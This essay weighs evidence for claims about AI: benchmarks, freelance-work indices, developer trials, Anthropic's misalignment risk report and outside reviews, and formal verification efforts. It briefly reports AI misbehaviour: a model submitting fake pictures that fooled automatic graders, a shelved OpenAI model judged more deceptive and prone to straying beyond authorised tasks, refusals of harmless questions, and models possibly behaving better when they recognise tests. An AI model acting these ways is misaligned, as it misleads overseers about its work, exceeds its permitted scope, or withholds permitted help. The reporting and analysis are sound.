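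OpenAI published the theorem with a full proof, under the company's name and with no human co-authors. It had outside mathematicians check the proof before the announcement, and nine of them wrote a companion paper at OpenAI's request to explain the proof. Sellke, who by then worked at OpenAI, helped check the proof inside the company.

OpenAI's staff were also more careful about how much the result meant. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts OpenAI consulted added that proving Erdős right would have been much richer mathematically than finding a counterexample. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers still called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University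 of Toronto found it exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

OpenAI chose these mathematicians and published their reactions, so the reactions are not a random sample of mathematicians' opinions. This matters little for the proof, because any specialist can check it for mistakes. The problem was also so famous that somebody would have known of an earlier solution.

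### One try and sixteen

Few claims about AI come with a proof. Most are based on test scores, and a system can score high on a test and still fail often in use.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the answers they calculated the chance that a model would be right on a single try, and the chance that it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

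The top five models got 96 to 98 percent on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. The table shows five of the 18 models. The last column, which is not in the study, shows what each model's 16-try score would be if its errors fell at random, which is its single-try score raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One try (%) | All 16 right (%) | All 16 right if errors were random (%) |
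|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try, but by 29 points when a model must be right on every try. The researchers counted Opus's refusals to answer harmless questions as failures, which accounts for about four points of that gap.

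All five models answered the same question correctly four times running much more often than they would have if their errors were random, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on one try and 97.5 percent when it had to be correct four times running, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

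A customer would find it hard to discover these weak spots by trying a system out. When one of the better models failed in a group, it usually failed just one of the four versions and got the other three right every time, so somebody who tried a single version would probably have seen nothing wrong. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although the researchers had checked that it was no less clear than the others.

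About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Letting a model reason for longer helps much less with visual questions than with text. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its 16-try score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

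The test exaggerates how often models fail on the simple questions that people actually ask. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in much the same way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they didn't choose questions because those models in particular had failed them.

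The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. People were right 90.8 percent of the time on the remaining questions, below the best models' score on a single try. They answered each question only once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how they would have done on 16 tries. The study does show that a model's single-try score overstates how reliable the model is for repeated work.

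Google's researchers graded the answers with a Google model, but OpenAI's models took first and second place, which makes favouritism unlikely. The researchers have published 112 of the questions and keep the rest private so that developers cannot train models on them.

### Paid work

A more direct way to find out whether AI can do a job is to give it the job. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this with freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the clients' instructions and files. The 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, computer games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

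An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as a professional. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The graders agreed 94 percent of the time. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a submission could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. These were cheap projects, worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000. The failures were often basic, such as corrupt or empty files, or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. At the time, the same companies' models were scoring very well on examinations.

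The score then rose very quickly.

| Date | Best system | Projects completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. Any forecast that relied on the 2.5 percent figure was out of date within a year.

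The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reported in *AI打工大排行* that some of the July rise came from the set-up around the model. A second agent now acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, three quarters of what the median project had paid a human, and up to $50 for the other models. American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but even if Claude Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6 percent and still come first.

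The Center for AI Safety also checked whether AI could replace its human graders and found that it could not. Automatic graders put the models in roughly the right order, but they overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, which a grader could have noticed only by opening the model itself. A company that used automatic graders would have reported a much higher score in good faith.

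A score of 41.3 percent represents a large amount of paid work, but a customer cannot tell in advance which projects will fail. The graders needed 11 minutes on average to judge each project, and they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a customer would not have. The index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to clients or colleagues.

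Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none did the work as well as Epoch expects of its employees. This is compatible with the freelance result, because a client who pays $200 for a logo may accept work that a manager would send back. Together, the two results show how much the answer to "can AI do the job?" depends on who judges the work.

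### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

People who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measured this in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

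The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, and the programmer would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers also knew their code extremely well, so AI had less to offer them than it would offer a newcomer. The result covered only one kind of programmer using the tools of early 2025, but many people retold it as a finding that AI slows programmers down, which shows that critics of AI can overstate a narrow result as easily as its sellers can.

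METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026, the source of its uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04. Programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore missing from the experiment, and METR decided to change its design.

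The update superseded the finding of a 19 percent slowdown, but the gap between believed and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, including the uplift of about 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. The staff may well be right that AI helps them a great deal, since the tools had improved a lot by then, but a survey cannot establish the size of the effect.

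### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Developers also make claims about safety, which are harder to check than claims about ability because they concern events that have not happened. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. In a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July 2026.

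Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that conclusion with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that a severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". A later claim is that, if such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, since Anthropic doesn't claim that it would reliably catch it.

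One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and could then behave better than usual. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which covers Claude among other systems.

METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

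METR also had a different reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and it gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. That reason will no longer apply as the models improve, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would miss this difference.

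METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed only some wording and a point of method in response to Anthropic's comments. Allowing a critical review to appear counts in Anthropic's favour, although outsiders can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

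Anthropic was much more open than VIPER's promoters had been. It published its uncertainties along with its conclusion, and critics' objections appeared within about two months. The conclusion is still much less well supported than a theorem, because each of the eight steps is a judgment and nobody has formally specified what a safe model is.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside review of these reports has grown quickly. In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In early 2026 METR ran a trial assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. That May, METR published two versions of its review of another Anthropic report because it expected Anthropic to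 revise the public report.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

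METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, after METR had received extensive non-public data. The section covers the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. This improves on the October terms because readers can at least tell when something important is missing.

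OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are less independent than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them, set the scope of their work or edit what they write. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, and very few people do this work. METR works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods would affect the outside checks on both.

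Even so, these assessors can see far more than VIPER's auditors could, or the investors who put money into expert systems.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

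With this decision, OpenAI gave up a release while it was competing hard with Anthropic and Google, which is better evidence that the company takes its tests seriously than any statement about its values. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI wrote and ran the tests and set the pass mark itself, and the agreements with outside assessors came more than a month later. Outsiders therefore know that one model failed, but they can't tell whether the tests would catch every model that ought to fail. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and ranked first in the consistency test by Kelly and colleagues. That test doesn't cover deception or whether a model keeps to authorised tasks.

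## Promises of provably safe AI and routine verification, 2023–2026

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, but a model that passes every test can still misbehave in a situation nobody tested. Since 2023, some researchers have wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe, much as Britain's Ministry of Defence once wanted suppliers to prove their code correct. Others expect AI to write the proofs, which would make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software.

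### Two proposals to prove AI safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that mathematical proof was the only path to powerful AI that people could be certain of controlling, and that this approach would "soon be technically feasible". However clever a machine is, it cannot prove something false, and a small, simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. They reasoned that people could therefore let an AI system they distrust design a program or a machine, as long as it also supplied a proof that the design met their specification.

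Hardware would enforce this. Computer chips would run only programs that came with proofs, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not work without them. A terrorist who wanted AI to design and spread a virus would then have to get past a check at every stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings they thought "far too messy" to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. This approach would exclude nearly every AI product now on sale.

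Both men also signed a more careful proposal with 15 other researchers, among them the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wanted every high-risk AI system to have three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
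- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right.

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 30 metres per second, and its world model assumes that braking always slows it by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car then needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the control program always starts braking at least 75 metres from a stationary obstacle, a verifier can prove that the car meets the specification of never hitting one. On ice, braking might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 225 metres to stop. A car that started braking 75 metres away would then hit the obstacle, even though the proof is still correct.

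Dalrymple and colleagues required the world model to cover all future effects that bear on safety. A car has many such effects, and a chatbot's include whatever people do with its answers.

They also used "guarantee" loosely, to mean a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. Few buyers would call an estimate a guarantee. Their case against relying on tests was stronger, since users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

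### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objected, much as Fetzer had in 1988, that a proof cannot guarantee how a machine will behave in the physical world. Dickson's example was the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed it on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

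Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder, because somebody would have to predict what it does inside a human body. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson doubted that human-level AI would help much, because experts had already spent millions of hours on these problems. Even if a DNA synthesiser came with a proof, its buyer would still have to check that the machine matched the one described in the proof.

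One of the first replies to Dickson was that he had criticised a harder goal than the one proponents had proposed. They had asked for synthesisers that provably refuse to make certain pathogens. Existing methods could probably prove this, because the program only has to compare sequences with a list. The proof would not show that the synthesiser refuses dangerous sequences missing from the list.

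Agustin Martinez Suñe disputed Dickson's claim that proponents expected a failure rate of zero, arguing that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but it works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, who promised machines for which harmful acts were "provably impossible".

Other defenders said that engineers need not verify today's messy systems because they can design new ones with verification in mind. This is a good answer for software that has to protect itself, but a critic pointed out that it doesn't help prove that a program won't harm anything else. A series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the bug before anyone had found it.

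Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, collected the objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and treated Dickson's critique as one of the two most substantial. The other was *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who said the biological proofs would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software but did not think it could replace other work on AI safety.

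Dickson was right to doubt guarantees about the physical world, and nobody has produced one since. His doubts about help from AI have held up less well. He accepted that AI would get better at proofs, and it has improved very quickly, but nobody has yet shown that it can supply the world models those guarantees need.

### What people have proved about neural networks

Researchers can already prove properties of neural networks, but only narrow properties of small networks. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, takes in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. For most of the networks, researchers have proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance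 and speed, the network never advises that the way is clear. The proof is now routine enough to appear in a software manual, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

These proofs get hard very fast as networks grow. A typical neuron passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might add the outputs of two such neurons, one given x and the other −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The aim is to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.

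1. Neither neuron can output more than 1, so the total is at most 2. That isn't good enough.
2. The verifier splits the problem. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0, so the total is at most 1.
3. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and the total is again at most 1.

Two cases were enough here, but each extra neuron can double that number. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers handle this by finding bounds that settle most cases at once.

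Researchers have compared neural network verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) invited entries for the seventh, in Lisbon in July. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the sixth in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, which α,β-CROWN won for the fifth year running. Even the best verifiers leave many problems unsolved. A recent method for choosing which neuron to split on let a leading verifier solve, in the best case, 57 percent more problems, so without the method it must have failed on at least 36 percent of that set.

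Many of the competition's problems concern image recognition. A verifier proves that no change below a certain size to the pixels of one photograph will alter the network's label for it. The proof covers only that photograph and doesn't show that the label is right. David Dalrymple, writing alone in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), acknowledged that such properties do not amount to "any physical kind of safety".

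The closest match to the three-part proposal is a separate contest, in which verifiers check a neural network together with a mathematical model of the machine it controls. In 2026 it had four tools and 12 problems. The systems people worry about are far larger: a language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 75,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Nobody has written a precise specification for a chatbot that never helps anyone to do harm, either.

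### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, budgeted £59 million for the idea. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect for "nuclear power and passenger aviation".

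Unlike the two papers, Dalrymple's plan made a checkable promise. By the end of the programme, AI would perform better and more robustly than existing operations in at least one narrow area, where its full use would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. ARIA also ruled out areas that scientists did not understand or could not measure well enough, such as new viruses, and so avoided the worst of Dickson's objections.

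Dalrymple gave a sample specification in which the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the world model produces a million possible futures, fewer than 100 may contain such a person. How strict this is depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that nobody runs the grid, a blackout would hurt many people in the comparison too, and the AI could hurt the same people without breaking the rule. This gap is easy to miss, like the one in the specification for the sorting program that returned zeros.

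ARIA has since changed most of the plan:

- In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning, almost a third of the budget, just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have the abilities that the award was meant to develop. He thought it "more likely than not we'd select zero successful teams".
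- It then dropped the next round of work on physical systems such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events had falsified it.
- Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

Ammann's new plan of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, moved the £18 million to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She thought governments were now less likely to agree in time on gatekeepers for AI. The programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack, starting with computer security. She also said it was an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system in question, which was Dickson's point about the machine on the bench.

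ARIA's retreat was far more open than most in either field, because it named the assumption that had failed and kept the original plan online. But it is unlikely to fulfil the promise to outperform grid operators before the programme finishes at the end of 2027. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after that, and nobody can hold ARIA accountable for delivering those.

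The replacement is easier to test, at least in the short run. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, ARIA sought three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week round, a team builds and verifies software for six weeks, an independent group spends a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week choosing a harder target. ARIA stated that a specification may be incomplete and that attackers may use routes it leaves out. It estimated that attacks involving only code, with no tricked employees or compromised suppliers, cause 30 to 40 percent of losses from cyberattacks. Even perfect programs would therefore not prevent most of the losses.

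The approach has a precedent. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, ran a DARPA programme in which verified software on vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood attacks by experts.

### Kleppmann's prediction

ARIA's change of plan depends on AI making proofs much cheaper. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made the general case in *Prediction* (December 2025), where he wrote that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that, for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The proof of seL4, the verified operating system kernel, took about half a person-day per line of code. He guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs, not many more than the 1987 estimate of under 200.

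AI changes this calculation because a mistake in a proof does little harm. If a language model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He could easily imagine proof-writing becoming fully automated within a few years.

Bugs are also becoming more dangerous, just as proofs are becoming easier to produce. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Another Claude model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In 1996 Hoare advised leaving rare errors alone, but that is much riskier now that AI systems can search for them.

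Kleppmann said that getting the specification right would stay hard. He thought writing a specification was far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could help, though subtleties might be lost in translation. The audit of SP1 Hypercube shows that this risk is real, because some of the theorems described the wrong instruction.

The best test of AI on this kind of work came out three months before Kleppmann's prediction. Researchers gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Those results are impressive for off-the-shelf models, but the models did not have to write the specifications, which is the part Kleppmann expects to remain difficult.

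ARIA's rounds will be a harder test. A team of two to four people can put in 60 to 120 person-days in six weeks, enough to verify 120 to 240 lines of code at seL4's rate. ARIA wants components that companies could put into service, and it expects each team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per round. If each team delivers thousands of verified lines, AI will have cut the labour of proof by a factor of ten or more.

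*The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from March 2026, found that the more demanding formal methods were still not widely used. Kleppmann himself suspected that habits, rather than technology, would soon be the main obstacle to adoption. The Verified Software Initiative had also expected ordinary programmers to use verification, but its deadline passed without that happening.

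### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The biggest advances since then have been in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is bigger than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher (Anthropic, November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). On 26 October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math reported that dozens of agents directed by its staff had worked through a human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days.

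Axiom Math's agents found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. These errors support what Maurer said in 1979 about proofs that no computer has checked. The agents' work also shows that computers can handle very long proofs.

Proving software correct may not be as quick as proving mathematical theorems. Theorems are often short, with very deep proofs. Software is usually the reverse, according to *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence*, with fairly shallow proofs and specifications that can run to thousands of pages. Anyone with some training can check that a single line states Fermat's theorem correctly. Checking thousands of pages of requirements for a payroll system or a hospital takes people who know the business, and they may disagree.

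Anthropic and Axiom Math also had finished human proofs to work from, and those theorems will never change. A company, however, may change its program every week, and each change can require a new proof and sometimes a new specification. AI is well suited to writing the proofs. Shallow proofs should be easier for it than Fermat's Last Theorem, so Kleppmann is probably right that the cost of proof will fall a long way.

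### The money and the deadlines

ARIA's £59 million is a large sum for formal methods, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about that much every hour in 2026. Private investors have put more than ARIA into companies whose AI writes proofs. Harmonic announced in November 2025 that it had raised $120 million, and Axiom Math started that autumn with $64 million. Investors are probably betting on the demand that Kleppmann predicts, since few people pay for proofs of theorems.

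The promises differ greatly in how easily anyone can check them.

| Who | Promise | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Provably safe AI becomes feasible | "Soon" | None given |
| ARIA, 2024 | AI with safety guarantees beats existing operations in one area | End of the programme | Comparison with current operators |
| Kleppmann | Formal verification goes mainstream | "The foreseeable future" | None given |
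| Harmonic | "Mathematical superintelligence" | None | None given |
| ARIA, 2026 | Verified security software that withstands attack | Every eight weeks until November 2027 | Independent attackers |

ARIA's newest promise is the most useful, because a team that fails will find out within two months. In September 2026, when the first round was due to begin, ARIA's *Funded projects* still invited more teams to apply. The attackers report to the teams and to ARIA, so the public can judge the results only if ARIA publishes those reports, including the ones on successful attacks.
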